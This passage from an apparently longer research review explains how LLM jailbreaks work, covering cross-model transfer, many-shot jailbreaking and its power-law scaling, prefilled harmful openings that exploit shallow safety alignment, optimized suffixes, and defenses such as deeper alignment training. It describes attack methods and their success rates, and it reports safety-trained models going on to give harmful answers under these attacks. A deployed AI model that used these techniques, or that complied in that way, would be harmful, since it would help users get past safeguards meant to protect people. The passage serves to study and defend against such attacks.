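*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides more direct evidence that shared learning matters. It covers 20 open models and 33 kinds of jailbreak, from invented personas to ciphers. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. They then scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of prompts on both models' lists by the number on at least one. Because the score uses only harmless prompts, it should not depend on how the models refuse.

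When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. This fits Gupta and colleagues' argument, since rotating a model's internal numbers would not change its lists of similar prompts.

To make two models more similar, the researchers then trained a Qwen model on a Gemma model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on the Qwen model's own refusals of harmful ones. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors, up from about 44. Jailbreaks that worked on the Qwen model then transferred to the Gemma model more often. The same happened in two other pairs of models, and also with suffixes that the researchers optimized on the newly trained models.

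The Qwen model had seen none of the Gemma model's refusals, so the increase can't come from copying them. The increase suggests that jailbreaks partly exploit how models represent language in general, not just flaws in safety training. But the harmless answers may have passed on a style of answering as well as a way of representing text, and the numbered-points experiments suggest that style can also affect refusal.

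The suffixes may also transfer to GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna, one of the main source models in 2023, learned from ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

The evidence fits a mixed account like the one for images. Some suffixes exploit patterns that several models have learned, while others depend on details of one model. Both are forms of adversarial vulnerability, and neither requires the model to have learned to refuse for the wrong reasons.

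### Predicting success across kinds of attack

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, a tool that predicted success under some attacks should also predict it under new ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), using 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods on five open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would comply, based on its activations at the last token of the prompt. Half of the training examples were successes, so guessing would have scored 50%.

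On new prompts from familiar attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, trained new probes without it, and tested them on it. Average accuracy was between 41% and 64% for four of the models, depending on the model and the type of probe. It was 74% to 79% for the fifth, Ministral 8B, which they note had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

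Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. The probes may instead have learned a shortcut, which was to recognize the jailbreak method a prompt used. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar methods just by recognizing them, but this wouldn't help with a new one. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

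Other evidence also points to several causes. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than ciphers do, and the three attacks that Chua and colleagues compared left different traces inside the same model. One explanation is unlikely to cover all of these cases, so evidence that suffixes exploit adversarial vulnerability doesn't show that jailbreaks in general do.

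Different causes may still affect some of the same features inside a model. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to adjust activations while the models answered 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Without any adjustment, compliance averaged 21% across the five models. It rose to 41% when the researchers pushed the activations toward what one type of probe associated with a successful jailbreak, and fell to 4.8% when they pushed the other way. The features picked out by the probes therefore affect refusal even without an attack, although the probes could not reliably predict which new attacks would succeed.

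## Long prompts filled with examples of compliance

In many-shot prompting, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. The dialogues are ordinary readable text, and a random selection of them can be enough to get past a model's refusal. This differs from an adversarial example in the usual sense because the attacker doesn't have to search over tokens or fit the text to a particular model's weights.

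The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, after reading a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word without instructions. Users depend on this ability, so developers can't simply remove it. During 2023, the longest prompt a leading model could read grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which left room for hundreds of examples.

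### From 5 examples to 256

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the assistant in the examples answered with insults. They ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0, and reported that the attack did not work at all with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. Their figures for harmful requests, which go up to 205 examples, show a gradual rise:

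| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A classifier counted any reply that did not refuse or push back as a success, and its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time. Other behaviors were easier to obtain. About 8 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and after about 128 examples all five models gave the psychopathic answer to nearly every personality question.

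The examples don't have to cover the subject of the final request, but they do have to be varied. When the final request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, leaving out the target subject weakened the attack, though it still succeeded more often as the number of examples grew. The model therefore seems to pick up a general pattern of answering whatever the user asks, which it is less likely to infer from examples on one subject.

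The attack also worked when Anil and colleagues swapped the markers that show who is speaking, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer." These changes even seemed to make it somewhat more effective. An optimized suffix, by contrast, greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples but had much less effect in longer prompts, perhaps because it depended on its position in the text.

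### The power law

A count of successes reveals little when nearly every attempt fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0 for a certain answer and larger for less likely ones, and averaged it over many requests. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the average followed a power law:

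$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

Here $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly examples make the answer more likely, and $K$ is a floor that remains no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

Suppose $K=0$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $C=8$. With one example, the average is 8, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 3,000. With 256 examples, it is 8/√256 = 0.5, or a probability of about 61%. Now suppose further safety training doubles $C$ to 16. The probability with one example falls to about 1 in 9 million, so the model looks far safer on short prompts. But 1,024 examples bring the probability back to 61%, since 16/√1,024 is also 0.5. If the training had instead halved $\alpha$ to 0.25 and left $C$ at 8, reaching 61% would have taken 65,536 examples.

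Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training acts like the change in $C$. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made a harmful answer much less likely when the prompt contained few or no examples. But the exponent did not fall, so enough additional examples could still overcome the training. The training may adequately protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but an attacker can reduce the number of examples needed by adding another kind of jailbreak that raises the starting probability.

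They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to 10 harmful examples followed by a harmless answer, and tested them with up to 30. Harmful answers again became less likely when the prompt had few examples, but the exponent hardly changed. When the examples in the prompt were harmless, the trained model gave harmless answers by default, and more examples no longer made them more likely. It had thus learned the intended behavior thoroughly, but harmful examples could still lead it to give harmful answers.

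#### The same curve on harmless tasks

The model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 showed similar power laws on six sets of harmless questions about logic, common sense and general knowledge. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack works by the same mechanism as in-context learning in general. If so, blocking the attack without damaging in-context learning, a useful ability, may be difficult.

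The shape of the curve is weak evidence by itself, because very simple mechanisms also produce power laws. Anil and colleagues describe one in which a single attention head averages a signal from each example. The average of $n$ random signals differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. These deviations go in both directions, so their direct effects on the success rate cancel out on average. The remaining effect depends on the square of the deviation, which is proportional to $1/n$. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Two tasks could both follow such a law simply because the model averages over examples in each.

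The effect of model size is another reason to suspect that the attack relies on a general ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and needed fewer of them to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. This would be surprising if the attack exploited a weakness that models outgrow. But size does not always affect the speed of learning. On two harmless benchmarks, a formula with the same exponent for every model size fit an older family of models well, and only the formula's floor varied with size.

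### A model as a mixture of behaviors

A theory from before these experiments predicts that long enough prompts can undo safety training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$\mathbb P=w\,\mathbb P_-+(1-w)\,\mathbb P_+$$

The weight $w$ of the bad component may be tiny, in which case the model almost always behaves well. But a prompt changes the weights. If the prompt $s$ consists of text that the bad component would be likely to produce, Bayes' rule gives new odds in favor of that component:

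$$\frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{\mathbb P_-(s)}{\mathbb P_+(s)}$$

Wolf and colleagues score the behavior in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

- The bad component has some weight, so $w>0$.
- Its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence adds more than $\beta$, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio $\mathbb P_-(s)/\mathbb P_+(s)$.

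They prove that for every $\epsilon>0$ there is then a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma+\epsilon$. The number of sentences they guarantee to be enough is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1w+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right)$$

If $w$ is one in a million, $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Reducing $w$ to one in a billion raises the requirement to only five. Training that makes bad behavior a thousand times rarer therefore offers little protection, as long as the behavior remains possible and distinct.

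Wolf and colleagues could not extract such components from a real model, so as a stand-in they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express disagreeable attitudes and prompted the original with the copy's text. The original started to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the prediction from their fitted curve. The same experiment on the version of Llama 2 without safety training gave a value of $\beta$ about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that safety training might make bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out.

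The most doubtful assumption is that the bad component stays bad after every prompt. A model could learn to comply in some situations yet refuse after a long run of harmful dialogues, and a component that did this would violate the assumption. The theorem also doesn't depend on how the model decides what to refuse, so it applies equally to a model that reacts to alarming words and to one that understands harm, as long as the model retains some tendency to comply.

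#### Fitting the theory to measured curves

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turns the same idea into a formula that can be fit to data. In the formula, each example shifts the odds between behaviors. Fitting it gives separate estimates of how likely a behavior is before any examples and how readily examples bring it out. On small models trained on artificial text for the study, the formula fit complete curves about as well as a power law. When fit to only the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest better than the power law did, with an average error of 0.049 compared with 0.062.

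They then compared the versions of Llama 3.1 8B with and without safety training. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior but had not made the behavior harder to bring back with examples, which agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding. In the small models, a modest amount of fine-tuning also mainly changed the starting probabilities, but more fine-tuning weakened the unwanted behavior itself. Larger models needed more fine-tuning for this to happen, so the limited effect of safety training may come from its amount as well as its kind.

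The two formulas predict different amounts of protection from further training. In the worked example, training reduced the probability with one example from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 9 million. Under the power law, the attack then needed four times as many examples. Under the Bayesian account, where each example multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, it would need only about twice as many. Both formulas fit existing data reasonably well, so estimates for prompts much longer than those researchers have tested are uncertain.

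### Training that flattens the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which shares an author with the original study, reported a more encouraging result. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 prompts, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers in the invented dialogue, and half used made-up ones, as an attacker would have to if the developer removed real markers from user input.

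Before this training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged only 4% of the model's replies acceptable after 48 examples of insults. After the training, it judged all of the replies acceptable. On two sets of harmful requests left out of training, the acceptable share rose from 71% to 99% and from 79% to 96%. For insults and for both of these sets, additional examples no longer made a bad answer noticeably more likely. On the set of harmful requests used in training, additional examples still made a bad answer more likely, but by less than before. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on that set at around 256 examples, which would take about four times as much text as the model could process.

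The training did little damage to the model's other behavior. The model could still learn a labeling task purely from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. Its style in long, ordinary conversations changed somewhat, and the judges usually preferred the original model's replies in those conversations. So at least in this small model, resisting harmful examples did not require a general loss of in-context learning.

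Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their result and that of Anil and colleagues to their own use of made-up markers. They found that training without these markers did not generalize. Prompt length may be another reason. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's training prompts had as many examples as their longest tests. Their results show that training can flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but not that the curve stays flat in a model that can read hundreds of examples.

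### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose that reading harmful examples affects a model much as fine-tuning on them would, but only while the model processes the prompt. They measured activations at the end of a harmful request in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared them with activations for harmful and harmless requests on their own. With one example before the request, the activations lay among those for harmful requests. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved steadily away, and with 16 examples they lay among those for harmless requests.

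Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations just before the reply mainly reflect the decision to refuse, so this drift may show that the model became more willing to comply rather than that it came to see the request as harmless. The drift also wasn't enough to ensure compliance, since Qwen2.5 7B complied with fewer than half of the requests even after 32 examples.

To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues approximate the change in the activation $Z$ on a request $x$ after $N$ examples as

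$$\Delta Z(x)\approx-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the model's error on example $i$, $\theta$ are its weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. The shift points in the direction that a small fine-tuning step on the same examples would move the activation. They describe this as an equivalence, but it holds only if the step is small and the model processes examples in this way. The formula also divides by $N$, so a hundred similar examples would produce about the same shift as one. It therefore does not explain why the attack grows stronger with more examples, unless $\eta$ also increases with their number.

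Their defense adds one harmful request and a refusal to the prompt. When they placed this pair after the attacker's request, the success rate of a 32-example attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the same pair at the start of the prompt lowered it only to 58.0%. Anil and colleagues had also found that putting refusals before a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0 lowered success only from 61% to 54%. If examples acted as updates that add up, their order would not matter. These results suggest that the text just before the reply influences it much more than earlier text does, which the fine-tuning analogy leaves out.

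### What the examples exploit

Many-shot prompting is hard to explain as the removal of a surface cue, because the final request keeps its original wording and the model would normally refuse it if it came alone. But a model could also have a shallow policy in a broader sense, if it learned to refuse only in prompts that resemble its safety training. Many-shot prompts are longer than most conversations and contain an unusual series of unrelated requests, so refusal might not carry over to them.

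Some evidence supports this. Targeted training worked well at the lengths it covered, as we would expect if the original training had left a gap. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) also traces the vulnerability to limitations in how models process long contexts. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the content of the examples also matters. In Anil and colleagues' tests, long prompts filled with examples about discrimination did not produce deception, while varied examples did.

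Another possibility is that the model mistakes the invented dialogue for a real one and continues what looks like its own past behavior. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its role markers to identify who is speaking. Models also adapt to new markers. When Anil and colleagues replaced the speakers' labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange," within a few turns the model's internal representations of these words came to resemble those of the real labels. This could explain why changing the labels did not stop the attack.

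But a model that can distinguish real dialogue from invented dialogue could still treat the invented replies as a demonstration of what the user wants. People often write such examples for legitimate reasons, such as showing a model how to answer customers, and expect it to follow the pattern. To resist the attack, the model also has to recognize that it should not follow this particular pattern.

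The evidence best fits the explanation that a strong general ability outweighs refusal, a form of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. The effect grows gradually, the examples can be about other subjects, and a small addition to the prompt can restore refusal. When Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after the 205-example prompt, success on requests involving deception fell from 61% to 2%. All the examples were still in the prompt, so the model was still able to refuse after reading them.

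A warning might work by making the model refuse everything, and Anil and colleagues did not measure whether it did. Chen and colleagues tested their added refusal on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 9.2% of one set with the added refusal and 9.0% without it, and 8.4% and 8.0% of the other. The added refusal did not make the model refuse indiscriminately in this test, but the harmless requests did not follow a long series of harmful examples.

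As with suffixes, this explanation doesn't show how good the model's rule for refusing is. The exponent measures how fast examples change the model's behavior, and the starting level measures how strongly the model refuses without them. Neither shows which features of a request make the model refuse, so a jailbreak that succeeds with 256 examples is poor evidence that the model relies on surface cues.

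### Resistance in newer models

Large commercial models have become much harder to attack this way. In Chen and colleagues' tests without added defenses, prompts with 32 examples succeeded on about 10% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. These two models were more resistant than Claude 2.0, but their rates had risen with the number of examples, so the examples still had some effect.

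More recently, He and Li (2026) write in *For Research Purpose Only* that many attacks built on fixed prompt templates no longer work on the leading models, and they list many-shot prompting among attacks of this kind. The resistance may not come entirely from the models, because developers can also place separate filters around them, which can stop the attack even if the model's response to harmful examples has not changed.

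## Refusals decided in the first few words of the answer

In many-shot attacks, a refusal just before the reply protected a model far better than the same refusal at the start of the prompt. The first words of the reply matter even more. Safety-trained models usually refuse in stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize." In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training takes a shortcut by changing mainly the first few tokens of the answer and leaving the rest close to what the model would have written before safety training.

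The researchers first tested how much an opening phrase alone reduces harmful answers. Without safety training, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. Starting each reply with "I cannot" and letting the model continue lowered these rates to 16.4% and 8.7%, and starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered them to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by refusing rarely goes on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to start with a refusal.

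### Measuring where training changed the model

To see whether safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, the versions from before that training. They took a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$ from another model, and fed both models the answer one token at a time. At each position $k$, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

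$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. Suppose only two first words are possible, one refusing and one agreeing. If the base model gives the refusing word a probability of 10% and the safety-trained model gives it 99%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the two models then make identical predictions for the second word, the divergence at that position is 0.

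In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, 2025).

Earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found that chat models also become more like their base models over the course of ordinary replies, so a falling curve is not specific to safety. Later words are also easier to predict from the words before them, which leaves less room for two models' predictions to differ. A more direct test is to begin a safety-trained model's answer without a refusal and see how the model continues.

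### Supplied openings

Qi and colleagues ran this test by supplying the opening tokens of a harmful answer as if the model had written them, then letting it continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to none of the requests without a supplied opening, 42.1% with 5 tokens, and 57.0% with 40. GPT-4 scored the replies, and only those with the highest harmfulness score counted as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) reports that a 25-token opening reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

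Fine-tuning experiments give further evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first tokens of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six updates, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the first few positions. They then repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. With a strong penalty on the first five tokens and a weak one afterward, the model gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests by the end of training, compared with 88.9% without a penalty. A weak penalty at every position left the rate at 86.2%, so most of the reduction came from the stronger penalty on the first five tokens.

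### A shortcut in the answer

This behavior fits the usual definition of a shortcut. In the training data, refusals come at the start of the answer, so a model that has learned "open with a refusal" does as well as one that has learned "don't produce harmful content." But once a harmful answer has begun, the first rule no longer prevents the model from continuing it. Almost any harmful opening exposes this failure, so finding it doesn't require an adversarial search.

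But the shortcut concerns which part of the answer training changed, not which features of the request the model uses. A model could detect harm very well even if this affects only the first few words of its answer. Another model could refuse because of the word "bomb" and return to refusing however its answer began. Supplying the opening of the answer leaves the request unchanged, so a jailbreak that succeeds this way gives little evidence about how the model recognized the request as harmful.

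The opening also matters for a reason unrelated to judging harm. As in Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, the supplied words strengthen the model's tendency to continue a text the way it began, while safety training has done little to strengthen refusal at that point.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute these early refusal decisions to the training data. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores on its own replies, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

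The way probabilities combine allows this to happen. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that token:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If training reduces the first factor to almost zero, the product is almost zero, even if the second factor is 1. The harmful answer is then very unlikely, but the model will still write all of it if someone supplies the first token.

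Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training changes a model's weights. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean the tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. Suppose the model gives a token the probability $p$, which it computes from a score $z$. The effect of that score on the logarithm of the probability, which training tries to raise for tokens in a good reply, is

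$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p$$

If the model initially gives the opening "I cannot" a probability of 1%, the push to increase its score is 0.99. For a later word in the refusal that already has a probability of 99%, the push is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that if the base model is nearly certain of each token after some point in the reply, a limited amount of training leaves its predictions after that point almost unchanged. The proof covers imitation of example replies and a common form of preference optimization. Preference optimization also trains on harmful answers to make them less likely, but the later words of a harmful answer are predictable from the earlier ones, so the push against them is weak as well.

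The theorem's assumption is stronger than the measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose quickly after the first few positions but leveled off at around 0.5. The average push on later tokens was therefore about half its maximum, too large to explain by itself why safety training changes them so little.

Bach and colleagues suggest another cause. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive a training signal from more of the reply than the weights behind later tokens do. They also found signs that safety training does affect later positions, but too weakly to prevent harmful replies on its own. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its replies, they compared its scores for possible next tokens with those of the base model and lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred, which exaggerated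 whatever safety training had changed. Attacks with four-token openings then succeeded on 0.2% of requests, down from 47.5%.

### Training models to turn back

If attacks succeed because refusal is concentrated at the start, teaching a model to refuse later in its answer should make them fail. To test this, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained it to refuse immediately, and the other half, to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests with its original answers, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

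| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst reply from many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Attacks that supplied the opening of the answer lost more than nine tenths of their success, so nearly all of that success had depended on the model's failure to refuse later in the answer. An experiment by Lyu and colleagues makes it unlikely that extra training had simply made the model more inclined to refuse. They trained the same model on the same safety data, either to refuse immediately or to refuse after a harmful opening. With 25-token openings, attacks still succeeded on 75.3% of requests after the first kind of training, but on only 3.8% after the second.

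The success of optimized suffixes dropped by about half on one set of requests and by 71% on the other, so part of it seems to depend on refusal being decided early too. The search looks for a string that makes the model open with agreement, which is less useful to an attacker if the model can still refuse later in the answer. Some of the drop may have other causes, because Qi and colleagues did not compare the result with ordinary refusal practice for suffixes. They did search for new suffixes against the retrained model, but still aimed only for an agreeing opening. A search that also tried to prevent later refusal might have done better.

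The size of the remainder is also uncertain. Bach and colleagues retested the repair and found that it reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 51.0% to 1.6%, far below the 18% to 19% that Qi and colleagues reported. But the original 51.0% had a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so the attack's success varied widely. Qi and colleagues averaged the three most successful of ten searches because some searches fail to find a working suffix, so their figures are closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

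One possible explanation for whatever remains is the attention dominance that Ben-Tov and colleagues found, since the suffix's effect on the template markers still mattered when they supplied the agreeing opening themselves.

The repair did less against attacks that disguise the request. When Qi and colleagues hid requests in computer code, the repair lowered the attack's success rate only from 82.5% to 53.5%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an automated rewording attack succeeded on 94% of requests to a Gemma 2 model with the same kind of repair, compared with 92% for the original model. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, a coauthor of the original study, calls deeper safety training necessary but not sufficient for more robust defenses.

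### Openings longer than the training covered

A model that had learned not to produce harmful content should turn back wherever the harmful text occurs. Qi and colleagues varied the longest opening in the training data and then tested each model with openings of different lengths:

| Longest opening in training | Success with 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
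| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Training with openings of up to 5 tokens gave little protection against 40-token openings. Longer training openings worked better, and training with up to 100 tokens still gave good protection against 160-token openings. When Zhang and colleagues used 500-token openings to test a Gemma 2 model trained this way, it refused only 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the dataset. The training still helped, since the original model refused almost none, but it had lost much of its effect. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token opening.

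The protection was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate with 100-token openings fell from 90% to 10%.

The position of harmful text matters as well as its length. To test whether a model that has started refusing will keep refusing, Lyu and colleagues inserted part of a harmful answer at a random point after a refusal had begun. Even after Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to refuse after harmful openings of 50 tokens, it continued harmfully in 18.4% of cases when the inserted text was 25 tokens long and 34.3% when it was 100 tokens long. Training on such insertions reduced these figures to 2.7% and 5.9%.

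As with KataGo's defenses, training worked well against the cases it covered but less well against variations that look minor to a person. The models seem to have learned to stop and refuse in familiar situations rather than whenever their answer becomes harmful.

Other training methods may spread refusal more evenly across the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged across three models, a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. The staged form also made the models more resistant to supplied openings. However, the measurements stop at position 128, well short of the lengths at which Zhang and colleagues saw protection fail.

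### Harm signals later in the answer

A model might continue a harmful answer because its activations no longer carry information that the text is harmful, or because they do but that information doesn't change its output. To look for this information, Zhang and colleagues inserted, at regular points within answers, the template markers that normally open the assistant's turn. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations at those markers to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations across several model families, and it flagged nearly all harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Activations at the last ordinary word of the answer were less informative.

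Inserting the markers also changed what the models did, which matters because a classifier trained on labeled examples can find information that the model never uses. When Zhang and colleagues let Gemma 2 continue from the inserted markers after a 500-token harmful opening, it refused in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with at most 1.3% without them. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to at least 90%. The models could refuse all along but seldom did unless something marked the start of a new answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models form refusals at the template markers.

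So a model can have useful information about harm at a point where it would not normally refuse. This is good evidence that refusing only at the start doesn't imply poor recognition of harm. It doesn't show that the model recognizes harm in the intended way, because the harmful material is explicit by then, as it was in Chua and colleagues' readings during the reply. The classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of a set of harmless requests with alarming words, so it was not simply reacting to those words. But the answers to such requests are harmless too, which gives the classifier more evidence than the request alone.

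### Moving the decision ahead of the answer

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the fact that refusal is concentrated at the start of the answer, rather than trying to spread it throughout. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation and it also writes a reply.

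The test used attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns, so that each message looks harmless by itself. After training, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the models for an assessment and a decision without training them raised the shares to only 66.3% and 71.8%.

Further experiments show that the decision largely controls the reply that follows. When Ma and colleagues replaced the model's decision with "refuse," even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. When they replaced it with "comply," the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained ones remained much safer. They also trained a version of Llama with the assessment but without the decision line. Its safety fell on every set of attacks, and on attacks written by people it fell below the original model's.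 Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The design still leaves the rest of the answer open to attack. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply, a few tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually, but training helped Qwen3 only slightly against longer openings. Ma and colleagues designed the defense for attackers who control only the user's messages and so cannot directly supply the start of a reply.

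Both models now decided before they answered, which gave better control over the decision, but they also became more likely to mistake an alarming phrase for a harmful request. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

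## Harmful requests reworded without alarming words

Optimized suffixes, many-shot prompts and supplied openings all leave the wording of the harmful request alone. Rewording is a more direct test of surface cues because it removes the cue and keeps the meaning, without a search against the model. A model that relies on alarming words should behave differently from one that judges harm:

| Request | Model that relies on alarming words | Model that judges harm |
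|---|---|---|
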